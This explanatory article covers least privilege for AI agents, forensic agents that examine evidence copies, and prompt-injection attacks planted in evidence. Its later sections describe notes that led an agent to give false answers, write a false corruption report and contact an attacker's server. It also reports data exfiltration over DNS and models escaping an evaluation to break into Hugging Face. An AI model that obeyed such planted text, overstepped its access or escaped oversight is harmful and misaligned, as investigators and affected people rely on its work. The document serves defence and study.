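# Least privilege for AI agents: working on copies instead of production systems

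## The principle and the levels of access an agent can hold

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions to finish a task. Besides producing text, as a chatbot does, it searches files, runs programs and queries databases, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes models "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". A tool is an operation the agent can request, such as reading a file or running a query. The model only writes the request, and the code around it, called the harness, controls which tools the model can call and checks what it does.

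Most tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder certain permissions. One token for a shop's database might allow its holder only to read the orders, while another might allow them to delete the database. The difference matters most in a production system, the live software, servers and data that real users depend on.

Companies now ask agents to investigate production systems to find out why a service failed, how an intruder got in, or what a dataset contains. An agent needs information to do this, but it rarely needs the power to change the system. It can often work on a copy, and people or separate software can make any changes that follow. It is harder to decide how much the agent should be able to read, because a copy of a customer database contains the same home addresses as the original.

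### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit damage from accidents and errors, and only secondarily from deliberate misuse. They also wanted to reduce the number of programs that someone has to audit when a misuse comes to light. Another principle is to deny access by default, so that a program gets only what someone has decided to allow. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), coding agents routinely invert that default because they inherit their operator's files, credentials and network access once installed.

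Few organisations follow least privilege closely, even for ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Unused permissions cause no visible trouble, so nobody removes them. This habit is tolerable with a program that does the same thing every night, but worse with an agent, which may try anything its permissions allow.

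Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an agent could damage or expose if it misused all its permissions. Assessing each permission separately underestimates it. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

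Least privilege limits what a program can do but does not determine on whose behalf it acts. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could collect usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

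The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare added the permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy attributed the problem to "authority stemming from two sources", the compiler's owner and its user, which the compiler could not keep apart. He proposed using a separate token for each file, which both identifies the file and permits writing to it.

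The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that approves purchases and has broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity.

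An attacker may need only text to misdirect a language model. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction, such as a phishing email that convinces an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares it to older attacks that exploit the storage of code and data in the same memory, because a model also takes in instructions and evidence together. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that blocking every instruction in this material would not work, because agents need some of them, such as tool documentation that is supposed to change what an agent does. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces prompt injection and the confused deputy to the same root cause, which is that real authority rests on a model's fallible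 judgement. Better detection lowers the risk without eliminating it, so the limits on an agent's permissions have to hold even when the agent has been fooled.

### Six levels of access

An agent that investigates a system can hold access at any of these levels, from least to most:

1. A reduced extract. Someone selects the relevant data, removes what the agent does not need, and sends the rest out to it.
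2. A full working copy. The agent reads a duplicate of the data, and the original stays untouched. Investigators of computer break-ins have long worked this way.
3. A disposable copy. The agent may change the duplicate freely, because its owner can throw it away. Some companies now give agents a separate database for this purpose.
4. Live reading through a broker. Software between the agent and the production system holds the credentials, checks each request and returns only what it allows.
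5. Direct live reading. The agent's own tools carry a read-only credential for the production system.
6. Live writing. The agent can change the production system.

The ordering of the six levels is this reference's own and is based on how close the agent comes to changing the live system. Existing scales grade only the operation. GitHub's roles, as Parkinson and colleagues note, go from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, and Amazon's cloud service sorts actions into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. The six levels also account for whether the operation touches the original or a copy, and what stands between the agent and the live system. An owner can combine levels, for instance by giving an agent a full copy of yesterday's logs and a broker for two or three queries about the system's current state.

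### One fault, seen from each level

Suppose that at ten in the morning, about one in three card payments at an online shop start to fail, and the owner asks an agent why. The cause is a stock-checking feature, separate from the payment software, that went live at nine. It opens database connections without closing them, and the database accepts only 100 at a time, so payment requests time out waiting for a free connection.

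With a reduced extract, the agent sees only the morning's payment errors, a few hundred lines about timeouts with names and card details removed. It can't break anything in the shop, and it can leak only those lines. But it may blame the payment company, because the stock checker isn't in the extract. Zhang and colleagues propose a "data minimizer", a component that passes a short-lived agent only the data its task requires. When the cause of a fault is unknown, that component (or a person doing the same job) has to select data before the investigation has shown what is relevant.

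A full working copy removes much of the guesswork. At half past ten, the engineers take a snapshot, a copy of the system's state at that moment, including the logs, settings, release history and database. The agent can now notice that the failures followed the nine o'clock release and that the database had run out of connections. It cannot see anything that happened after the snapshot. It still cannot harm the live shop, but it can leak every customer's address and order history, along with any passwords that engineers left in the settings files.

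On a disposable copy, the agent can run experiments, such as sending a thousand invented orders through a duplicate shop with the stock checker on, then a thousand with it off, and counting the failures. If it wrecks the duplicate, the engineers start another. The danger is that the duplicate may still be connected to outside systems. If the copied settings contain the real key for the payment company, the invented orders may charge real cards. The agent can also leak whatever the full copy held, and running software has more ways to send data out than files on a disk.

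The agent asks the live database, through a broker, how many connections are open and which programs hold them. It learns that 94 are open and that the stock checker holds 88 of them. The answer is current and exposes no customer data. The agent can do little damage as long as the broker limits how often it asks and how much work each question causes. However, the broker's credential allows more access than any single answer requires, so somebody might trick the broker into misusing it, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

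Direct live reading lets the agent run any query on the production database and see records as customers create them, but it also lets the agent leak all of them. A read-only credential stops the agent from altering orders, but its queries can still do harm. Each one occupies one of the scarce connections, and a search through every order since the shop opened could slow the database until the remaining payments fail too.

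With write access to the live system, the agent can switch off the stock checker, and payments recover within a minute. The same permission might let it restart the database halfway through an order or delete the orders table because of a wrong diagnosis. The agent can also leak data in new ways, for example by changing the address to which the shop sends its daily sales report. All of this can happen without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

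### Four things to protect

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three kinds: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. The corresponding goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the shop, these mean that customers' details stay private, orders stay as customers placed them, and the checkout works. An investigation adds a fourth goal, that the agent's conclusion is correct, because an owner who acts on a wrong diagnosis can cause the damage that the agent had no permission to cause.

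Working on a copy protects the integrity and availability of the live system even if the agent misbehaves. An agent that makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction can delete every order in a copy of a shop's database without interrupting sales. This protection holds only if the copy contains no working credentials for the live system and copying doesn't overload that system.

Confidentiality remains unresolved. Many agents run on a model that another company hosts, so whatever the agent reads has already been sent outside the shop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats permission to read a document as separate from permission to transmit it, and requires permission to disclose the inputs when an agent uses a hosted service. The 1975 paper used the term "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.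 For an agent, this means closing its outbound channels (the ways it can send data out of its environment) or leaving the sensitive data out of the copy. Ranked on confidentiality alone, the six levels would come in a different order, since a full copy exposes the whole customer table and a narrow broker exposes a count of connections.

Working on a copy also doesn't guarantee that an agent's conclusions are correct. The copy can be out of date or incomplete, or contain text that an attacker planted, and the agent won't reliably notice what is missing. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that developers typically train models to produce answers that resemble highly rated ones, rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and that even agents with tools may fall back on what the model already contains without saying so. The agent with the reduced extract may therefore deliver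 a confident verdict against the payment company when it should have asked for more data. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) is a benchmark for this situation, in which authorisation limits the evidence available to an agent. More evidence would often help, but adding data to the copy increases what can leak.

### Why agents make the rule harder to apply

The developer of a conventional program, such as a phone app, knows what it does and can list the permissions it needs in advance, and a reviewer can compare that list with the code. With agents, as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a request in ordinary language. Their example is a browser agent that a user asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the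 user then asks for a summary of the issue, the correct permissions change. Wiping the agent's memory and working out new permissions from scratch would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

An agent's needs can also change within a single task. Someone who knew only that "payments are failing" would not have listed the stock checker's database connections among the resources the agent needed. Zhou and Zhang observe that the plan is often incomplete when the user gives the agent authority, and that different ways of reaching the same goal can involve different resources. The first grant has to be broad enough for the agent to investigate, while limiting what it can do with what it finds.

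Agents are useful because they are flexible, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to grant broad sets of tools and credentials at initialisation. Access can also become too broad over time. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for making repairs.

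Giving an agent little access at first and asking a person to approve each extension works poorly if the person approves requests without weighing them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Some of those approvals were surely right, but a person who says yes that often is probably not considering each request. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that no single fixed set of permissions can deliver least privilege for a general-purpose agent.

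The available permissions are often too coarse. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that common authorisation systems grant a general ability to transfer money, even when the user's task calls for only a transfer of $100 to Bob.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can decide what access a task needs, by asking them to list the files to read, write or execute. Frontier models both withheld access that the task required and granted access that it did not, according to the summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026). Tu and Tu also trained a small model to use only the access a task needs. On their own held-out tasks, the share of attempts in which it finished the task safely rose from 64% to 98%. On an outside benchmark whose prompts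 contained no hints about privilege, the trained and untrained models were statistically indistinguishable. Tu and Tu recommend using such training in addition to permission checks rather than in place of them.

The remaining option is permissions that change while the agent works and are controlled by something other than the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines least privilege for agents this way, with a scope that adjusts as the task changes and explicit authorisation for each escalation. This standard is demanding. Saltzer and Schroeder already warned that letting running programs request changes to their own access "introduces much complexity into protection systems". The Australian Signals Directorate recommends verifying identity and authorisation again at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that was correct at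 start-up but no longer is.

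## Forensic agents that examine copies of compromised machines

Starting up a hacked computer to see what happened can change it, because the operating system opens files as it starts and can alter the record of when someone last used them. Investigators in digital forensics, the field that reconstructs events from the traces people and programs leave on computers, therefore learned to work on copies long before there were AI agents. Agents now do some of this work, using the same procedure for making a working copy, with the same limits.

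### Making a copy that others can check

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the procedure for disks in 2006. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* gives roughly these steps:

1. Connect the original disk to a write blocker, and the write blocker to the computer that will make the copy. A write blocker is a device or program that lets the computer read the disk but stops it from writing to it. Forensic Focus' *New NIST Forensic Tests Help Ensure High-Quality Copies of Digital Evidence* compares it to a one-way valve.
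2. Compute a hash of the original and record it. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from data. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different string.
3. Copy the disk bit by bit. An ordinary backup takes only the files that the operating system lists, while a bit-by-bit image also captures deleted files and the unused space where fragments of old files survive.
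4. Compute the hash of the copy and compare it with the first one. Then hash the original again, to check that the copying did not alter it.
5. Store the original securely, keep one copy as a master, and analyse a second one, the working copy, with read-only access. If someone damages the working copy, the master can supply another.

Investigators store the hashes on paper or on media that nobody can overwrite, because a person who could change both the copy and its recorded hash could hide the change. They also record the disk's serial number, the version of the copying software and every step they took. These notes support the chain of custody (the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did with it), which helps investigators answer a later accusation of mishandling.

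Hashing the working copy again after the analysis shows whether the examination changed it. In *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a NIST review of the scientific basis of digital forensics, Lyle, Guttman and colleagues explain that this check is reliable because finding two different files with the same hash would take an unreasonable amount of computation. That is true of current algorithms such as SHA-256, but no longer of MD5 and SHA-1, the two most common when NIST wrote the 2006 guide, because researchers have constructed such pairs for both.

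Matching hashes show that two sets of data are identical. If the working copy has the same hash before and after an agent's analysis, the agent has left it unchanged. But if someone falsified a log before it was copied, an exact copy will still match it. Lyle and colleagues warn that changes made to mislead an examiner may be hard to detect. A matching hash also doesn't show whether the copy contains everything relevant or whether the agent interpreted it correctly. It can't be used to detect a leak either, because reading data doesn't change its hash.

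A second hash of the original disk can differ from the first although nobody wrote to the disk, because a solid-state drive may erase deleted data on its own, even behind a write blocker.

NIST tests write blockers by trying to write to a drive through them. The tester fills a drive with known content, computes its hash, sends every write command for that type of drive through the blocker, and computes the hash again (NIST, 2017). Another program then checks which commands, if any, wrote to the drive. The test can cover every command because the list is finite.

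Many of the systems that agents investigate have no disk that investigators can remove. Lyle and colleagues note that investigators cannot use a write blocker on a running computer, its memory or cloud storage, and usually can't on a phone. The data may change during copying, and copying memory may require loading a program that overwrites part of it. A hash can still reveal any later changes to the snapshot, but there is no stable original to compare the snapshot with. Copying can also slow a live system and use much of its network capacity. Under the 2006 guide, investigators weigh how complete a copy must be against how important the system is. For example, the guide says they don't need to shut down a critical server with hundreds of users just to collect one person's files.

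### Protocol SIFT and protection by instruction

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, maintains the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of more than 200 forensic tools. Many of them require long commands that are hard to remember during an emergency. Rob T. Lee, the institute's chief AI officer, connected the tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and called the result Protocol SIFT. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by programs called MCP servers.

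In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Lee describes an analyst who asks Claude in plain language to find hidden programs in a copy of a computer's memory. Claude lists the running programs by two methods and notices one that appears on only one list, a common sign that a program is being hidden. It finds that this program is connected to an outside address and extracts it for study. Lee says this takes 12 minutes instead of 90. Lee also tested the system with more than 40 students. Two-thirds reached findings noticeably faster, while the rest struggled to describe what they wanted after years of typing commands from memory.

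Lee worried mainly that the model would invent evidence. In Protocol SIFT, established forensic tools therefore produce the evidence, while the model chooses which tools to run and interprets their output. Its rules prohibit the model from summarising raw data directly. The system logs the model version, prompt, tool and raw output at every step so that a person can check each finding.

None of this prevents the agent from altering the evidence. *VeriSIFT*, a rival design built for a later SANS competition, criticises Protocol SIFT because its "evidence guardrail is a prompt". The prompt instructs the model not to modify evidence but doesn't remove its ability to do so. Conference Intel's *SIFT* (2026) reports that Claude Code had root access to the workstation in Lee's conference demonstration. Root access normally allows a program to change anything on the machine.

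The damage an agent can do to the evidence depends partly on whether the investigator kept a master copy. If the agent deletes a file from the working copy, someone can make a new copy from the master, and only some time is lost. If the agent is working on the only image, the loss may be permanent. Even with a master, an unnoticed change can spoil the findings. For instance, an agent might save its notes in the evidence folder and later mistake them for something the intruder left behind.

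SANS's descriptions of Protocol SIFT conflict. Lee promises "court-admissible evidence" in the article's subtitle, but SANS Institute states elsewhere that the system is experimental, has not been validated for forensic soundness, and is not admissible in court. When SANS Institute (2026) launched the competition to improve Protocol SIFT, it acknowledged that the system hallucinated more than the team would like.

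### Protection in code

The competition's call for entries, *The Speed Problem* (2026), required teams to distinguish restrictions in the prompt from restrictions in the architecture. Teams that relied on prompt restrictions had to report what happened when the model did not follow them.

One architectural restriction is a read-only mount. Mounting a disk image attaches it to a computer so that programs can open the files inside. If the mount is read-only, the operating system rejects any program's attempt to write to those files. This protection is weaker if the agent has root access, because it can then usually remount the image with writing enabled.

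Another protection is to replace the shell, a program that runs almost any command, with typed tools. A typed tool is a function that does one job and accepts only certain kinds of input. The call for entries suggests offering functions such as `get_amcache()`, which reads a Windows record of program files, in place of `execute_shell_cmd()`. The agent then cannot delete a file through the server, because the server has no tool for deleting. Vobbili, who built an entry, came to see this as a stronger protection than any improvement to the prompt.

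Typed tools can also reduce mistakes. *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics* (Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a request to list the deleted files on a disk image. With a general tool that runs any command from a forensic toolkit, the model has to choose the right program, write its options correctly, and know that an asterisk in the output marks a deleted file. A slightly narrower tool runs the right program but still leaves the model to interpret the asterisks. With the narrowest, `list_deleted_files_using_fls()`, the model only has to decide when to use it. Hilgert and colleagues call this scale the "inference constraint level", meaning how little a tool leaves to the model's interpretation. Narrow tools take more work and forensic expertise to build, and a developer has to anticipate what investigators will ask.

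*VeriSIFT* combines several of these restrictions. Its server offers five read-only tools and won't start if the evidence file's permissions allow writing. It computes a SHA-256 hash when it opens the file, which an investigator can check again later, and it logs every tool call. The winning entries in the competition also kept logs, which SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* describes as "audit chains" that use SHA-256. In a typical audit chain, each record includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the links that follow. The log also needs protection from the agent, which could recompute the hashes if it were able to rewrite the whole chain.

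These restrictions work only if the agent has no other way to reach the evidence. A server without a delete tool offers little protection if the agent can open a shell and delete the same file. Valhuntir's *Architecture* describes a forensic platform that also runs on the SIFT Workstation. When users connect Claude Code to it, the agent can still run its own shell commands outside the platform's MCP servers, so Valhuntir records those commands and runs them in a sandbox that limits what they can change. Other agents that connect to the platform don't get the sandbox.

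Valhuntir also restricts the tools it offers in two different ways. Its Linux server blocks about ten destructive programs and allows everything else, so a harmful program that nobody thought to list will run. Its Windows server runs only the 31 tools in its catalogue, following the old principle of denying access by default. Neither server passes commands through a shell, which makes it harder to hide a second command inside the first. On both, findings remain drafts until a person approves them with a password, so the agent can't approve its own work.

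### The Find Evil! competition

SANS ran the Find Evil! competition from April to June 2026 and required every entry to extend Protocol SIFT. According to SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), 291 teams submitted working code and 123 qualified for judging. Ninety practising incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations, an average of about 14 per qualifying team.

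The judges first ran the entries on real case data. They then attacked the safeguards, trying to make the agents alter the systems under investigation. They tried direct tampering, path traversal (using a file name that leads out of the permitted folder) and command injection (hiding a command inside a tool's input). Finally, they reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the raw data.

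SANS reports that almost all of the 123 finalists blocked the attempts to alter evidence, and credits protections in code rather than instructions to the model. It doesn't say how many entries failed or how many attacks each one faced. The teams also knew in advance that judges would score where they enforced their restrictions and whether they had tested them. The result is good evidence that developers can build this protection when asked, even if they are new to the field. Caleb Evans, who built the winning entry, had no security background. The result is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary forensic agents have such protection.

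The most specific result on tampering is for Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth. It refused all 14 destructive attempts, and the evidence hash did not change. SANS does not say whether the judges or the team made these attempts. Fourteen is also few compared with NIST's test of a write blocker, which covers every write command. A tester can check every tool that a typed server offers, but not every input that a model might give it. If one in ten possible attacks could succeed, a random selection of 14 would include none of the successful ones about 23% of the time.

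FindEvil, the fourth-placed entry, checks its program code for operations that could write to evidence. Its team wrote 102 security tests, and found and fixed two flaws in its own safeguards during development. The team also reports that, in its own tests, the agent found 98.6% of 552 attacks, missing about eight.

The winner, Mulder, has 145 typed tools and challenges its findings before writing the report. In one investigation it made 773 tool calls across 11 systems and 120 gigabytes of evidence. A judge, Luke Pearson, ran it on a test disk image and reported that it identified 119 of 143 artefacts of compromise (traces left by the intruder), missing about one in six. His figure covers only one image and doesn't include false alarms, but the test was independent of the team and the number of traces was known.

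An untouched copy makes these misses easier to correct, because another investigator can run different tools on the same data. On a live system, the missed traces may have disappeared by the time someone looks again.

SANS also promotes the speed of the original Protocol SIFT. In a live demonstration, Lee typed "find evil" and received a complete analysis of a computer's C drive in 14 minutes and 27 seconds. SANS claims in its announcements that this work can take human responders a week or longer, but on its page about the winners it says that an analyst traditionally needs a day. Conference Intel's summary of Lee's talk gives two to three days. Assuming eight-hour working days, the agent was about 33 times faster than a person who needs one day and 166 times faster than one who needs a five-day week. The agent was probably much faster than a person, but it is unclear by how much because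 none of these accounts includes a timed human analysis of the same disk.

### Intact evidence and wrong conclusions

Blocking changes to a disk image stops an agent from planting false evidence there, but it doesn't stop the agent from reporting something that the image doesn't show. SANS's conclusion that fabrication was "effectively ruled out" therefore goes further than the competition's results.

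*witness*, another forensic tool by Vobbili, is based on the view that autonomous agents invent malicious activity more often than they miss it. For example, an agent may swap two digits in a network address or mistake the investigator's own copying software for a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. The tool accepts a finding only if ordinary code confirms that the cited output contains what the agent claims. Mulder similarly checks every citation of evidence against its log.

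Such checks catch invented citations, but an agent can cite a genuine record and misunderstand it. *VeriSIFT*'s published demonstration illustrates how this could happen. The tool marks a claim as confirmed when at least two artefacts support it. Here it confirms that someone ran the program `notepad.exe`, based on a Windows event log, an Amcache entry and an artificial record labelled as such. The event log does record a program starting, but according to Valhuntir's guidance, an Amcache entry shows only that a file was present, not that anyone ran it. *VeriSIFT* states that the conclusion would survive the loss of any one source, yet without the event log there would be no genuine evidence that the program ran. The event log and the Amcache file also come from separate public collections of samples, so their agreement is weak evidence about any single computer.

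Some of the competition's winners test their own conclusions. TRUDI, which placed second, received a briefing that listed signs of an intrusion. On its 54th tool call, it searched for them, found nothing, and rejected the briefing. In Protocol SIFT++, a second component called the Skeptic reruns tools to try to disprove the first component's findings. When one judge independently reproduced an analysis, the system withdrew an earlier claim to have found a rootkit. Another judge reported that a finalist had retracted four of its own false positives. These examples are encouraging, but SANS does not publish a rate of false findings across the 123 entries.

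Published accuracy figures need similar care. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) had a model search 2,000 rows of data from a phone image. It identified 42 potential items of evidence, and 40 were correct. They also report 100% recall, but only by assuming the model missed nothing. Pearson's figure of 119 out of 143 is lower but more informative, because it includes items the agent failed to find.

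### Hugging Face and the place where a copy is processed

In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said its own models had done it after escaping from a security evaluation. Hugging Face then used agents to find out what the intruder had done. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 events.

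The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, details such as addresses or file names that can reveal the same intruder elsewhere. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Reading a recorded log requires no permission to change the affected systems. The company separately closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials. Hugging Face does not report how many mistakes the agents made.

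Hugging Face first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The analysis required sending them large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and ran it on its own machines. It says this kept the attacker's data and the credentials referenced in the log within its environment.

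That assurance can cover only the analysis with GLM-5.2. A provider generally has to receive a request before its filter can block it, so some of the attacker's material probably reached a provider during the first attempts. The disclosure doesn't say whether those requests included any credentials.

A credential in a copied log is as useful as the original until someone revokes it. The agent that reads the log may have no access to production, but anyone who obtains the log could use the credential to get in. An owner therefore has to decide where to process a copy as well as what the agent may do to it. With a hosted model, the disk image can stay on the investigator's workstation, behind a read-only mount, while the text that the tools extract from it goes to the provider. SANS says that one of the winning harnesses requires only an API key (the credential for sending requests to a model)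 for whichever model an organisation chooses. A reader of Lee's article asked how investigators could reassure clients whose sensitive logs might go to a model provider.

Hilgert and colleagues suggest that an MCP server could replace names and other identifying details with consistent stand-ins before the model sees them. The investigator would keep the means to reverse the substitution. A developer would have to design this for each kind of case, and a missed identifier would still leak. In Hugging Face's case, substitution could have hidden the credentials, but it probably wouldn't have satisfied the providers' filters, since the agents needed to study the attack commands themselves. Narrow tools also help, because a list of deleted files reveals less than the contents of the disk. The server also needs checking, because, as Hilgert and colleagues point out, a malicious one could do its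 forensic job perfectly while sending case data over the internet.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that they should test their tools on real malicious material, since a hosted model that works in an ordinary exercise may block evidence from an actual attack. Running a model locally requires suitable hardware and people to maintain it, and the organisation may have to accept a weaker model. Hugging Face does not compare GLM-5.2's analysis with what the hosted models would have produced.

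A local model keeps data inside only if the agent's environment has no open outbound channels. The Storm Center describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment blocked ordinary web requests but allowed DNS queries, which computers use to look up website addresses. Check Point showed that a program could hide data in the names it looked up and receive commands through the same channel. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it. A forensic agent whose environment had a similar gap could leak a copy without altering it, for instance by following instructions the intruder had left in the evidence.

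## Instructions planted in the evidence: three attacks on agents reading a copy

A suspect who expects investigators to search a computer with an AI agent can leave text on it for the agent to read. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, planted such text on disk images and had an agent investigate them. The agent worked on a copy it could not alter, but a single planted note made it give a false answer. In two further experiments, the agent could also write files or use the network, and other notes got it to do so on the suspect's behalf.

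### Why forensic evidence is hostile input

An assistant that sorts email may come across one malicious message among thousands of ordinary ones, but a suspect may have written or arranged most of the material on a seized laptop, and has a strong reason to mislead its examiners. The examiner can't protect the agent by leaving out suspicious files, because the investigation is about those files.

Security logs have a similar weakness. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser sends. Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) that an attacker can put a message to the model in the same request as the attack, and the server will store both.

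A suspect who guesses which commercial forensic product the investigators use can test notes against it in advance without seeing their set-up, because the product comes with the same prompts and workflow for every customer. The guess has to include the right version, since prompts probably change between releases.

Planted text can work as a false claim, such as an altered date, or as an instruction, depending on the reader. A person who finds a memo labelling a file irrelevant will probably treat it as a claim to check, while a model may treat it as an instruction. This makes defence harder, because a program that scans evidence for instructions won't flag a false claim.

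### The perception gap

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three readers of the same evidence: forensic tools, the human examiner and the model. They call it a "perception gap" when these readers don't all see the same thing. For example, a suspect might type an instruction in white letters on the white page of a PDF. The forensic tool extracts the text regardless of its colour and passes it to the model, but an examiner who opens the PDF doesn't see it.

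In July 2026, a litigant in Connecticut hid tiny white text in court filings instructing any AI system to side with them, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Someone at the court noticed unusual white space and found the text. The court doesn't use AI to review filings. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against the litigant. Asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed one and ignored it.

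Examiners can't count on a model to report planted instructions. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, had models grade essays and research papers containing planted demands for full marks. The leading models mostly resisted, but they mentioned the planted text in only 1.4% of trials. In a forensic case, this omission matters even when the model gives the right answer, because an attempt to manipulate the investigation is itself evidence.

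The difference between what an examiner sees and what the model reads depends on the examiner's tools. An examiner who opens the PDF can miss the white letters, but one who reads the extracted text in a forensic program will see them.

### Three planted notes

The experiments used Autopsy, a program for examining disk images. Its MCP server gives an agent 18 read-only tools limited to the open case. Autopsy's *MCP (Claude Desktop) Integration* says a future version may let the AI add a score or label, but not remove one. The model was gemma-4-12b, a small open model running on the examiner's own computer.

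Each note was unhidden plain text in an ordinary file. Breitinger and colleagues assumed that the suspect expected investigators to use an agent, and that the examiner would read the agent's answer without closely checking the files behind it.

**Reading only.** The disk image held two photographs labelled as rhinos and a note made to look like the output of picture-recognition software. The note misidentified the animals as triceratopses and included an instruction to drop the old label. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the agent answered no and cited the note.

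An attentive examiner would have questioned a photograph of a dinosaur. The model can process images, but the agent couldn't check these because Autopsy's server returned every file as text. This is the reverse of the PDF example, since the examiner could see decisive evidence that the model could not. Breitinger and colleagues also tried less absurd notes, including some claiming that investigators had to exclude the files for legal reasons, but they report no success rates for these variants.

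**Writing files.** Autopsy gives an agent no way to save its findings, so an examiner who wants a written record has to attach another tool. The researchers attached a general file server limited to one folder and its subfolders. The planted note contained an instruction to record in the examiner's working folder that the disk image was corrupt and its data unreliable. A suspect can't know that folder's name in advance, so the agent had to find it. The agent listed the folders it could reach, searched them and wrote the file. The evidence was unchanged, but the examiner's computer now held a false report of corruption that a colleague might believe.

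**Using the network.** An examiner might give the agent a tool for fetching web pages so that it can consult internal documentation. In a test with such a tool, a third note claimed that the agent had to register its review at a web address before answering. The agent fetched the address, and the request reached a server that the researchers controlled. In a real case, this could alert the suspect to the examination.

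Before making the request, the model wrote in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but it complied anyway. A safeguard that depended on the model becoming suspicious would have failed in this run.

### How often such attacks work

Each experiment was a single live run, so the three results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. In wider testing, all three attacks also worked on a larger version of the same model. The false-answer attack worked on one other small model, and the file and network attacks worked on two others. Breitinger and colleagues did not test the large commercial models that many investigators would use.

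Many attempts failed because the agent never opened the note. A full Windows disk contains many files, and a note has no effect on an agent that lists files without reading them. Larger models also followed the notes less often. The attack therefore works only on a model capable enough to find the note but not to reject it. More thorough agents may find more notes, so fewer attacks will probably fail because the note went unread as agents improve.

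In a controlled test, Kim, Kim and Min (2026) wrote 300 artificial messages of the kind found on a phone, made 9,000 variants containing instructions, and asked an analyser based on GPT-4o to sort them into normal and suspicious. The analyser gave the attacker's chosen label in 31.3% of cases. Making innocent messages look suspicious worked 54.1% of the time, and making suspicious ones look innocent only 8.5%. The easier attack could therefore be framing someone, which might only require sending the victim a message.

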